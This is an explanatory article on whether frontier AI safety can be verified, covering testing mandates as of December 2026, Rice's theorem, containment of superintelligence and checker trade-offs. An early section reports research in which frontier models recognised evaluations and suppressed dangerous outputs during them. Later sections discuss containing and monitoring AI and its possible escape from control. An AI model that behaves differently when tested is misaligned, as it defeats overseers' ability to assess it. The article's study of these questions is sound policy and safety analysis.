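# Unverifiability arguments in disputes over mandatory pre-deployment testing of frontier AI

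## The dispute over testing AI models before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train these models on very large amounts of text, code and images, and people use a single model for thousands of purposes, from drafting letters to finding flaws in software. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating such a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Developers already do some of this testing by choice, and government bodies in the United States and Britain test models too. Lawmakers, companies and critics disagree about whether the law should require it. No test can prove that a model is safe. Few of them contest this, and much of their disagreement starts from it.

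### What a test consists of

In a simplified example of a typical test, with invented numbers, a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's network for someone with little skill. Testers build a copy of such a network on isolated machines, include the kinds of weakness that real networks have, and hide a marked file on one server. They give the model a command line and tell it only to fetch the file. They switch off the filters that would normally block such a request, because they want to know what the model can do and an attacker may find a way around the filters. They run the task 100 times, and a script records whether the model gets the file each time.

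Before the test, the developer wrote down that it would not release the model without added safeguards if the model succeeded in 20 or more runs. The model fetches the file in 34 runs, so it is judged to have the capability. The developer delays the release while it restricts who may use the model for such work and tests the restrictions.

Thirty-four successes in 100 attempts show that the model can do the task. The developer would have learned less from three successes, because 97 failures would show only that the model usually failed on this network, with these tools and this prompt. A more skilled user might get better results, or the model might have recognised the test and held back. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites research by OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which frontier models detected evaluations and suppressed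 dangerous outputs during them. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. Even without it, a test can establish a danger far more firmly than it can rule one out.

A testing mandate is a law or binding rule that requires such testing before release or makes release depend on it. Without one, the developer in the example chooses the question, sets the threshold, may move it afterwards, and need not tell anyone the result. The US government's current voluntary reviews leave most of this unsettled. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. In a TechCentral article on plans for an AI standards body, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, says that voluntary compliance makes the outcome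 "only a suggestion, not a standard". He says comparable international bodies, such as the Basel banking committee, worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

A mandate can require a developer to test its model, publish the results, let an outsider do the testing, or wait for permission to release. These requirements differ a good deal, and people who argue about "mandatory testing" often have different ones in mind. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, said that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies also had to fix what the testers found (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

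### One premise and three conclusions

An unverifiability argument is one whose main premise is that no procedure can establish that a model is safe. The premise has a stronger and a weaker version.

The simplest unverifiability argument is that testers can try only a finite number of the endless inputs users could supply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words. A machine that tried a million of them every second for a century would get through about 3 × 10¹⁵. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber any test set, and real inputs also include long conversations, files and web pages. The columnist of Semafor's *View* similarly saw "little expectation" that anyone could truly certify a model as safe, because people use the technology in every industry and safety evaluations depend on knowledge from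 past mistakes.

The other version relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The plain version allows that safety might be established by means other than testing, such as a mathematical proof about the model's internal workings. Those who cite the theorem hold that it rules out such means too, however much time or money is spent. Whether a theorem about all programs applies to one particular model is a separate question, and a writer can accept the plain version without accepting the stronger one.

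From this shared premise people have drawn three conclusions, and each needs a further premise of its own.

According to the futility argument, lawmakers should not mandate tests because a pass does not mean that the model is safe, so a mandate causes delay and paperwork, and perhaps a false sense of security. This conclusion follows only if one also assumes that a test that falls short of proof is not worth the burden.

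The pause argument is that developers should stop until someone can verify safety, because a single failure could be beyond repair. Semafor's columnist compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe over decades of accidents, regulation and better engineering. If AI could escape human control altogether, he wrote, it would be "the first technology in history where we can't afford to learn that way". The theorem is hard to reconcile with this argument, because if verification is impossible in principle, a pause until verification exists would never end. Not everyone who wants slower development wants a halt. In July 2026, CBS News reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

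The remaining position, held by many regulators and evaluators, is to require tests and treat the results as evidence. On this view, the three successes in 100 bear on how likely the danger is, and the 34 successes stop a release that would otherwise have gone ahead. The added premise is that tests track real danger closely enough to inform a decision, and that officials will not mistake a pass for a guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes a related approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims.

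### What the rules require in December 2026

The measures in force mostly require developers to assess their own models and disclose their findings. Measures that would let an outsider delay a release are still proposals.

| Measure | Who examines the model | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The provider | Evaluation and adversarial testing of the most capable models; no approval step | Duties apply since August 2025 |
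| California SB 53 | The developer | Published report, with risk assessment results, before release | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Published report before or at release | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor checks compliance | Annual audit | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| White House vetting | Federal agencies | Access to the model for up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
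| White House accord | Internal team and external auditor | Monitoring of model safety and internal controls | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and registered outside evaluators | Tests and periodic outside evaluation; a judge may halt a model | Private draft in November |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Review up to 30 days before release; later, a required pass | Proposal; companies in talks in September |
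| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | Audits, model cards and incident reports | Introduced in July; revision outlined in November |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency | Compulsory review before release | Introduced 10 November |

The European Union has the closest thing to a testing mandate now in force. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Mills gives August 2025 as the starting date for the Act's "high-risk" systems, but those fall under a different set of rules. Australia may go further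 by requiring independent evaluations of frontier companies, under a bill that Mills describes as not yet passed.

California's SB 53 works through disclosure. Each large developer must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* summarises as outcomes with more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. Before releasing or modifying a frontier model, the developer must also publish a report that includes the results of its risk assessments, but the state sets no standard that those results must meet.

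New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. It covers models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer violates the act if it fails to follow its own published framework, so a company that promises a test has to run it, even though the law prescribes none. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit.

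Illinois goes beyond self-reporting. It will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, an overview of the American rules. In this kind of compliance verification, the auditor checks whether a company has done what it promised, which can succeed even where nobody can show that the model itself is safe.

At the federal level, testing remains voluntary. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency (NSA) and a period for reviewing models before release, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. The administration finished the detailed framework by early August but kept it confidential, and in September CBS News found no indication of when it might be published. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and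 called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell what Astra had to do to satisfy the reviewers. The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. In November, the Associated Press reported in *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) that staff of the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety were reporting informally to a White House office.

The White House accord of late September is a pledge by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation that relies on independent audits and internal controls. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. On that day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum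 standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

Proposals from company heads would go further. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for mandatory third-party testing and a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models and submit to periodic review by outside evaluators, whom they could pay as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, only from a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)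 still described the text as an early, private draft.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in July, in which AI companies would fund a standards body and the government would oversee it, like the body that polices American stockbrokers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust" (quoted in ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*), a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the US market. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year. Rubio-Licht reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing its creation in mid-September.

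Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, which can block a model's release only by showing a grave danger, and tests are well suited to showing one. The final stage of Hassabis's plan puts the burden on the developer, who must earn a pass, so someone has to decide how much evidence a pass requires when safety cannot be proven.

Congress is considering bills of both kinds. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes. The FRONTIER Act relies on independent audits, model cards (published descriptions of a model) and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's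 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also have barred states from adding certain duties. Under a 19 November summary, more protective state laws would instead stand, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that no revised text had followed.

These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, see a mandate from voters to act on AI but no settled plan, and think the states may move faster.

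## Rice's theorem and what it says about one AI model

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, is correct and has a short proof. Its relevance to testing a single model depends on exactly what it covers.

### The theorem and its proof

Here, a program is anything that takes an input and either produces an output or runs forever. A semantic property depends only on a program's behaviour, so two programs that behave identically either both have it or both lack it, even if their code differs in every line. One example is "never outputs working instructions for a nerve agent". "Has fewer than 100 lines" is not a semantic property, and anyone can check it by counting. The computing threshold in the EU's AI Act is not semantic either, since it concerns how a developer made the model. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

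Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and in finite time, whether the program has that property. In symbols, let φₓ be the function that program number x computes, and let S be a set of computable functions, such as the safe ones. The function φₓ is undefined for inputs on which the program runs forever. If S contains some computable functions but not all of them, then whether φₓ belongs to S is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every x.

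The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H could do this correctly in every case. Someone could then write a program D that takes any program's code as input, uses H to determine whether that program would stop when run on its own code, and does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When D is run on its own code, it stops exactly when H's answer is that it won't. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such algorithm can exist.

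Now take any program P and any input i, and suppose that an engineer wants to know whether P halts on i. She writes a new program, Q:

```
Q, whatever its own input:
    step 1: run P on i, showing nothing
    step 2: output the forbidden text
```

If P halts on i, Q goes on to step 2 and is unsafe. If P runs forever, Q never reaches step 2, so it outputs nothing and is safe. The engineer could therefore submit Q's code to a universal safety checker, without running it, and learn from the verdict whether P halts on i. She could do the same for every P and every i, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no universal safety checker exists.

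The same construction works for any non-trivial semantic property, so a cleverer definition of safety does not help. If a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, some other program G has it. Let Q first run P on i and then behave like G. Q then has the property exactly when P halts on i. If the program that runs forever has the property, we choose a G that lacks it, and Q has the property exactly when P does not halt on i.

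### From the theorem to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, is the best-known application to AI. They consider a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human, and ask whether it is possible to predict if a program R, given the state of the world D as its input, will harm humans, and whether a control system could let R run only when it will not. Their proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which works like Q above. It runs an arbitrary Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer, with unlimited memory), sealed off from the world so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then calls a routine that harms humans. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if and only if the Turing machine halts, which makes both predicting harm and perfect containment undecidable.

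The proof so far concerns the set of all programs. To apply it to a single superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given to it as data. The machine must have this ability, they write, because it and its surroundings are arbitrarily complex. They also assume that it has at least one operation that harms humans. Since any program can now be part of the machine's input, the question of whether this one machine would do harm is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could answer it correctly for every input.

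That is a problem for a monitor that watches the machine while it runs. Someone deciding whether to release the machine needs to know whether it is safe on every input it could receive, and on these assumptions it is not. A machine that can carry out HaltHarm will do harm when given HaltHarm together with a program that halts, so a tester can establish that the machine is unsafe without solving an undecidable problem. The theorem rules out a perfect filter on the machine's inputs, which matters more for safeguards after release than for a test before it.

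Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets a specification. They accept that it works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that it cannot help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to solve problems like epidemics or climate change has to be written in a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as input. This is a judgement about what useful machines must be like, and it does not follow from the theorem. Their practical conclusion is also milder than the paper's title. They write that people who decide whether a machine is harmful must, at best, accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Few regulators of any technology would demand zero error, although the paper offers no way to reduce the rate.

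### All programs and one program

In its February 2021 *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) mainly argued that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

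An example in Alfonseca and colleagues' paper illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on a blank tape among all halting machines with the same number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. In 2021 the exact answers were known only for machines with fewer than five states. The five-state record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and about 40 other machines seemed to run forever, though no one had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that this means the complexity of the method needed grows without limit as the number of states rises.

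Strictly speaking, a question about one program cannot be undecidable. The program is either safe or not, so one of two trivial algorithms, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer. Knowing which one requires a proof, and there may not be one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, invokes Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that these include statements that a system is safe. CSER's reply thus removes the guarantee that a search for a proof will fail, but the search may still fail.

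Most programs that people have proved correct were written with a proof in mind. CSER mentions operating systems. The best-known case is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines of C, whose developers wrote a precise specification and designed the code so that they could check it against that specification. The LessWrong essay *design implement and verify* gives a small example of the opposite practice. A routine for adding a and b first runs some Turing machine for a steps, and returns the wrong sum if the machine has halted by then. The routine is correct only if the machine runs forever. Someone building a calculator doesn't need to sort all such routines into correct and incorrect ones, because she needs only one routine that adds and can write it without the Turing machine.

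A frontier model is one particular program, as CSER's reply requires, but nobody wrote it in a form that is easy to follow. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and no developer can point to the part of the model that implements "do not help with weapons". A proof would also need a precise specification of harmlessness, which nobody has.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations that provably have the desired property and keep it when combined. Infinitely many systems could be assembled from these operations, and all of them would have the property. Their worked example is halting. The layers of an ordinary neural network consist of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions, each of which takes a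 fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers must halt.

Once a system is guaranteed to halt, the designer can add a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless dummy answer instead. The combined system will satisfy the judge on every input, whatever the network has learned, and the proof takes a few lines.

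The proof guarantees only that the system satisfies the judge, so if the judge fails to recognise a weapon recipe disguised as a cooking question, the system will give out the recipe. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main difficulty, and add that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable without making any system aligned. Harmlessness is also harder to preserve than halting when parts are combined, because several harmless answers can add up to a harmful plan. The paper restates known theorems and reports no experiments. It contributes to the dispute by showing that a designer who controls the architecture can prove that some properties of an AI system hold for every input, so Rice's theorem does not make all such proofs impossible.

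### A checker that may reject safe programs

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and is right about every program. A regulator might tolerate some mistakes, depending on which kind. A sound checker never approves an unsafe system, and a complete checker never rejects a safe one. No checker that always finishes can be both, but either one alone is easy to build, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A sound checker's practical value depends on how many safe systems it approves.

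Suppose a rule forbids programs from sending data over the network. A checker reads a program's code and approves it only if it contains no network commands. If its list of network commands is complete, the checker never approves a program that breaks the rule, and it always finishes. It does reject some harmless programs, such as one whose only network command is in a branch that never runs. The programmer can delete that branch and submit the program again. Compilers for many programming languages similarly reject any program that might mix up numbers and text, including some that would have run without a fault. Programmers accept this because rewriting the code is easy.

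Sound but incomplete checking is possible in principle for neural networks but mostly out of reach at present. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) report that all the methods they know of for verifying safety properties of transformers, the design behind today's language models, are incomplete. Impossibility results about perfect checkers therefore do not directly apply to these methods. They add that many methods for verifying or interpreting transformers are also unsound. A developer whose model fails a sound check also can't fix it by deleting a branch of code, and may have to retrain it without knowing which change would help. Later theorems, such as the one stated in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), deal more directly with what a checker must give up to be sound.

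A checker can also err in the other direction, as testing does. A tester with unlimited time could run a program on all its possible inputs side by side, one step of each at a time, so that a run that never ends doesn't hold up the others. If some input leads to forbidden output, she will see it after a finite wait, but if none does, she will wait forever without being able to conclude that the program is safe. The imbalance between showing danger and showing safety, familiar from the break-in test, therefore remains even with unlimited time.

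### A model with a finite number of inputs

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that can use unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with a fixed amount of memory and no new input has a finite number of possible states, and if it returns to one of them, it repeats itself forever. An observer who waits long enough can therefore tell whether it halts. *design implement and verify* makes the same point, stating that the theorem no longer applies when we consider only programs that fit in the universe.

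Take a language model whose weights no longer change. It has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it accepts an input of 1,000 tokens, and it must stop after 1,000 tokens of output. It always picks the most likely next token, so each input leads to exactly one output. The number of possible inputs is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

Including shorter inputs would add only about 0.001 per cent to the total. An algorithm could run the model on every input in the list and have a judge examine each output. The model is safe by the judge's standard if every output passes, and unsafe otherwise. This procedure always finishes with the correct answer, so the safety of this model is decidable.

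Most deployed models choose their tokens partly at random, and the usual method gives almost any text a tiny chance of appearing. Safety therefore has to mean that the probability of forbidden output stays below a stated limit for every input, since "never" would be too strict a standard. With limits on length, a computer could calculate those probabilities in a finite number of steps too.

Nobody will ever run such a procedure. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were a computer testing 10²⁰ inputs a second, and they all ran for 10¹⁸ seconds, which is more than twice the age of the universe, they would test 10¹¹⁸ inputs. That is one part in 10⁴⁸⁸² of the list. A thousand tokens is only a page or two of text, and a model that accepts a million has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Gumbau Mezquita compares this with chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ positions. Each position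 has a definite best result, but no computer could work through them all.

A more sophisticated method than trying every input might exploit the network's structure. Melo and colleagues mention dividing the inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checking each region. Sälzer and colleagues report results that limit what such methods can achieve. They study transformer encoders that read a text and return a single verdict, as a spam filter does, and ask whether any input produces a given verdict.

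| What Sälzer and colleagues assume | Can an algorithm always find the answer? |
|---|---|
| Idealised encoder, inputs of any length | No; the question is undecidable |
| A limit on the length of the input | Yes, but the question is NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the limit is written down |
| Numbers stored in a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware | Yes, but the question is NEXPTIME-hard |

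Every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case, and mathematicians have proved that this is unavoidable for NEXPTIME-hard problems. Models that generate text are a different and generally more powerful class, so checking them is unlikely to be easier. But these results concern the worst case within a whole class of networks, so, like Rice's theorem, they cannot show that a particular model is hard to check.

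Gumbau Mezquita, replying to Melo and colleagues, accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe. He denies that this is enough, because certifying that a property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. He also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a property of a self-modifying system will survive the system's next change.

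The demand for a certificate covering all configurations goes well beyond what the laws and bills on testing require, since they cover actual models. Self-modification is a more serious problem. The obvious remedy is to test each new version, and California's law already requires a new report before a developer releases a modified model. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a new certificate comes too late, because the changed system is already acting while someone checks it. This is a good objection when a system rewrites itself while in use, but it doesn't apply when a developer makes the change and holds back the new version until the tests are done.

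### Agents with tools and memory

The model in the example turned one text into another, but many people now use such models as agents. Software called a harness runs the model in a loop, lets it issue commands, browse the web and write files, and feeds the results back to it as input. A model that can store notes and reread them is no longer limited to a thousand tokens.

A deterministic language model that reads inputs of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that external memory can remove this limit. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory through a simple script. In each cycle, the script fetched a prompt from the memory, passed it to the model, and stored the values it found in the reply. With a suitable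 set of prompts and no change to the model's weights, the combination exactly simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, so it could run any program if given unlimited memory.

A year later, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed the need for external memory. Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 reads from the front of a text that serves as the memory and adds its output to the end. With a single system prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a rewriting system that can simulate a universal machine. The result depends on letting the text grow without limit, but commercial services cap its length.

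*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) places the obstacle to verification in the loop between the model and a computer. The model has fixed weights, a finite vocabulary and a fixed amount of computation per token, but connecting it to a computer makes the whole system "virtually unbounded". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formally links such systems to Rice's theorem. If the agent, its task and its environment all have descriptions that a computer can simulate, the record of their interaction is a computable function, so the theorem applies to it.

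Tools also weaken one of CSER's replies, that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. They could, but coding agents are useful largely because they run whatever code a task calls for. A user might tell such an agent to run a script and, when it finishes, send the customer database to an outside address. As in HaltHarm, whether the harm occurs then depends on whether the script halts.

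The company can still protect itself without solving the halting problem. It can deny the agent permission to send the database anywhere. Like a sound checker, this blocks some legitimate transfers along with the dangerous ones, but nobody has to analyse the script. Alternatively, the company can stop every script after an hour. Running a script for an hour in a sealed environment then shows whether it finishes in time. Melo and colleagues recommend a similar limit, a counter that forces the whole system to a final state. They warn that a model that always halts can become part of an agent that never halts once someone puts it in a loop.

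Every real agent has a finite disk and a finite budget, so the theorem never strictly applies to one. This helps little in practice, because a single megabit of memory, a tiny fraction of what a phone holds, allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Testing agents is also hard for a reason unrelated to computability, because their behaviour depends on websites, colleagues and other agents, and nobody has a complete description of those to put into a proof or a test.

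### Unpredictability in practice

CSER concedes at the end of its reply that predicting what a program will do may be possible in principle but impossible in practice, because complex programs have consequences their makers did not intend. CSER calls this a great potential source of risk. One can argue for practical unpredictability without Rice's theorem, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and have neither a specification to test against nor a full picture of the world in which the model will act.

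Rice's theorem does not measure how unpredictable a particular AI model is. It applied to the programs of 1953 as much as to those of 2026, and it applies no more strongly to more capable models. Size and complexity don't determine how hard a program is to predict, either. Mathematicians failed for decades to work out what some five-state Turing machines do, while much larger payroll programs run without surprising anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not lead to a nuclear launch. People still use their phones, with good reason. The paper says computability theory cannot answer whether similar confidence would be justified for a superintelligent machine.

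*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Undecidability alone does not imply this, because a computer that could run any program is still entirely predictable while it runs a simple one. CSER points out that people, too, could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, yet their actions still follow some logic. Finding out how often a given model does something dangerous, and under what conditions, requires examining that model.

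## Proofs about what any safety checker must give up

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and never errs about any program. It leaves open which weaker combinations of properties a checker can have. Several recent preprints, discussed below, address that question, though none appears to have passed peer review yet. Interest in such limits predates them. Gumbau Mezquita credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017 to describe the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and intelligent agents. In 2023 Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic published a survey of impossibility results about AI in *ACM Computing Surveys* and noted that such results often share one self-referential construction.

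### Sound, complete and fast

The main claim of *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) is that a checker can have any two of the following properties, but never all three: soundness (it never approves an unsafe system), completeness (it never rejects a safe one) and tractability (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size). Agarwal gives each system a score between 0 and 1 for its behaviour over all possible inputs, and calls it aligned if the score reaches a stated level.

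| Checker | Sound? | Complete? | Fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver for small neural networks | Yes | Yes | No; exponential time in the worst case |
| Approves only programs that contain no network commands | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approves everything | No | Yes | Yes |

Part of the argument is that a sound and complete checker cannot be fast. For ordinary feedforward networks, checking even simple conditions is NP-complete, so a fast method exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem implies that no sound and complete checker exists, however slow. Agarwal concedes that today's language models, with their limited inputs and finite precision, fall under the NP-completeness result.

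*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a similar claim about hardness and extends it to standards that tolerate some error. It assumes that a safety check must cover the worst case on every input. It also calls a "safety-critical AI system" a logical impossibility. This follows from the paper's definitions, not from the complexity result. Yao takes safety-critical engineering to require a complete list of failure modes, and AI to be a technology for tasks where nobody can write such a list. Yao's options for the future include accepting some risk that verification cannot eliminate.

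A toy example illustrates the rest of Agarwal's argument, which concerns fast, sound checkers. A system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a hidden threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It is aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 per cent of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two values. A tester who tries no input there must either approve both systems, which is unsound, or reject both, which is incomplete.

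The toy example also gives a lower bound on the damage. If the tester tries n inputs, they leave at least one gap of width 1/(n + 1) or more. Suppose the line between aligned and misaligned systems runs through the middle of that gap. A sound tester must then reject every system whose threshold lies in the gap, including the aligned half. The thresholds of the aligned systems that she wrongly rejects span at least

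1 / (2(n + 1)).

With nine inputs at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, this is 0.05. A system counts as aligned here if its threshold is at most 0.05, so she rejects every aligned system.

This bound depends on setting the standard at the worst possible place after the tester has picked her inputs. A tester who knows the standard in advance can try the single input 0.05. The output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so one test correctly sorts every system except the one with θ exactly 0.05. Even without knowing the standard, she could choose each input based on the previous outputs and halve the remaining range each time. Nine tests would then locate θ within 1/512. Neither method works on a language model, because its inputs do not lie on a line with one switch from bad to good. For the same reason, Agarwal's formula gives no figure for a language model.

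The argument also assumes that the checker has access only to the system's answers. A checker that can read the toy system's code can look up θ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. The trilemma still holds for large networks if P ≠ NP, because the difficulty of analysing them is enough to establish it. But limits on testing from outside do not automatically apply to someone who can inspect the model.

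The checker that looks for network commands does read the code, but it rejects some safe programs. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle measured how often a similar rule does this. He classified every machine of a simple type with three to five internal states as safe or unsafe, then applied a checker that approved only machines containing no forbidden operation. It never approved an unsafe machine, but it approved only 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five.

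Agarwal tried sound, fast checking on a neural network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. The checker calculated a guaranteed minimum output for a whole region at a time. It certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square. For the full square, the guaranteed minimum was 0.0002, so the checker did not certify it. Agarwal presents this as the predicted loss of completeness. However, the network was correct at only 95 per cent of the points on a test grid, so its output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere in the square, in which case the checker was correct not to certify it.

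### Where ordinary tests fall

Agarwal classes benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, as complete and fast but not sound. However, they are complete only relative to the pass mark, which is a proxy for safety, so a safe model can still fail. For example, the break-in test described at the start could fail a model that would never attack a real network. The trilemma limits a checker to at most two of the three properties, and a checker may have fewer.

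Agarwal's toy example of a complete and fast checker is a procedure that always returns "aligned". A month of skilled red-teaming is also classified as complete and fast. The trilemma therefore explains why passing a test does not guarantee that a model is aligned, but it cannot distinguish a demanding test from a worthless one. The two differ in how likely they are to approve a dangerous model, and Agarwal notes that evaluators have no true measure of alignment against which to calibrate that probability.

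The paper recommends only that anyone who claims a model is safe should state which property their method gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it leaves out. This is good practice with or without a theorem. The title *No Certificate for Alignment* overstates the proofs. They rule out a fast procedure that certifies every aligned system and no others, but a particular system may still have a certificate.

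### Fixed machines and machines that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita reaches the same trilemma without relying on finite sampling. His argument for finite machines uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The proof translates any Turing machine M into a statement that is true in a finite structure exactly when the structure contains a complete record of M running until it stops. Such a structure exists if and only if M stops, so a method that could certify, for every M that runs forever, that no such structure exists would solve the halting problem.

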